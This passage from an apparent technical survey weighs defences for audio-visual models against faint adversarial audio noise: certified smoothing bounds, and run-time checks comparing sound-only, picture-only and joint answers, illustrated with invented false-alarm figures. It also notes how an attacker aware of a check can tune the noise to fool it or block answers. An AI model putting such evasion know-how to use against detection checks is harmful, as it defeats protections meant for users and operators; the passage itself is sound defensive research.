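*MMCert* (2024) takes a vote over small random samples of the input, each keeping up to 5 per cent of each stream. The paper tests this on emotion recognition from speech video, where a clip has 108 frames and 79,380 audio elements. Suppose each sample keeps 1 per cent of the audio and the attacker has altered 50 elements. The chance that a sample contains none of them is $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.6, so at most 40 per cent of the votes can change. If the right answer had 90 per cent of the clean votes and its rival 10, it still narrowly wins. *MMCert*'s own bound may be tighter than this estimate,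 but it also holds only for a limited number of altered elements. The faint noise studied here alters every element, so the method gives no guarantee against it. It also requires special training, because ordinary models do badly on such sparse inputs.

Gaussian smoothing limits the size of the noise instead. It adds random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each copy. If the leading answer wins a share $p_1$ of the votes and the runner-up $p_2$, no perturbation with a Euclidean norm below

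$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A perturbation of 0.002 on each of 160,000 samples has a norm of 0.8. Even with shares of 99 and 1 per cent, certifying it requires $\sigma\approx0.34$. In a recording with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05, that noise would have nearly 50 times the energy of the sound. A model could still answer correctly from the picture, but it would have to do so almost without hearing anything. The certificate would then mostly confirm that the model doesn't use the sound.

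Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, derive a joint certificate for changes to text tokens and image pixels. They tested it on safety filters for text with images, so it doesn't yet cover sound with video. Yang, Wei and colleagues instead train a fusion network to raise the lower limit on the size of a successful perturbation, which the baseline section describes. Combined with adversarial training, their method was the runner-up that lost by 2.28 points on Kinetics-Sounds. Its guarantee depends on how accurately each encoder's sensitivity is estimated.

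### Comparing answers at run time

A developer can leave the model unchanged and run it three times on each clip: with the sound alone, with the picture alone and with both. If the answers conflict, the system can refuse to answer or send the clip to a person. Hussain and colleagues recommend consistency checks between the streams in their SoundBreak preprint but don't test any.

How well such a check works depends on how often the sound and picture conflict in clips that no attacker has altered. People add music to holiday videos, narrators talk over wildlife footage, and a siren may pass behind the camera. In the invented figures below, a service handles 10,000 clips a day, and an attacker has altered 20 of them.

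| Kind of clip | Clips | Share flagged | Clips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and picture match | 8,480 | 5% | 424 |
| Sound and picture honestly differ | 1,500 | 80% | 1,200 |
| An attacker altered the sound | 20 | 90% | 18 |

The check catches 18 of the 20 attacks, but only about one alarm in 91 is real. Catching all 20 would barely change this, since it would add two real alarms to more than 1,600 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the check would have to flag no more than 0.18 per cent of unattacked clips.

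The joint answer doesn't distinguish attacks from unaltered clips whose sound and picture conflict. Suppose someone asks what sound is in a clip that shows a dog while a real siren sounds off screen. The sound-only and joint answers are "siren", and the picture-only answer is "dog". A successful attack on the audio of a barking dog gives the same pattern. A joint answer that matches neither single-stream answer would be more suspicious, because unaltered clips should seldom produce one. But an attacker who knows this rule can optimise the noise to fool the sound-only run as well.

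The strictest rule is to answer only when all three runs agree. An attacker who controls only the sound can't introduce a wrong answer, because any answer the system gives must match the picture-only run, which the sound doesn't affect. But the sound can then only block answers, so the system can never correct a mistake in the picture-only run and loses the main benefit of fusion. An attacker can also stop the system from answering by making the sound disagree.

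The strict rule also leaves many clips unanswered. Tian and Xu's separate networks get 66.08 per cent of Kinetics-Sounds clips right from the picture and 35.99 per cent from the sound. On at least 30 per cent of clean clips, the picture network is right and the sound network is wrong, so the strict rule gives no answer. Pretrained models with better single-stream accuracy would leave fewer clips unanswered. On questions that only the sound can answer, such as whether a dog is barking or growling, agreement with the picture-only run is mostly luck.

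A softer check compares the scores of the single-stream models and flags large differences. Yang, Lin and colleagues tried something close to this when they gave their odd-one-out network the class scores of separate models instead of the encoders' raw features. On EPIC-Kitchens, the network's accuracy fell from 67–89 per cent to 41–56 per cent. The features evidently carry evidence of tampering that the class scores lose, so comparing features is better when they are accessible. An omni-modal model behind a public interface exposes only its answers, and each check takes two more runs of the model.
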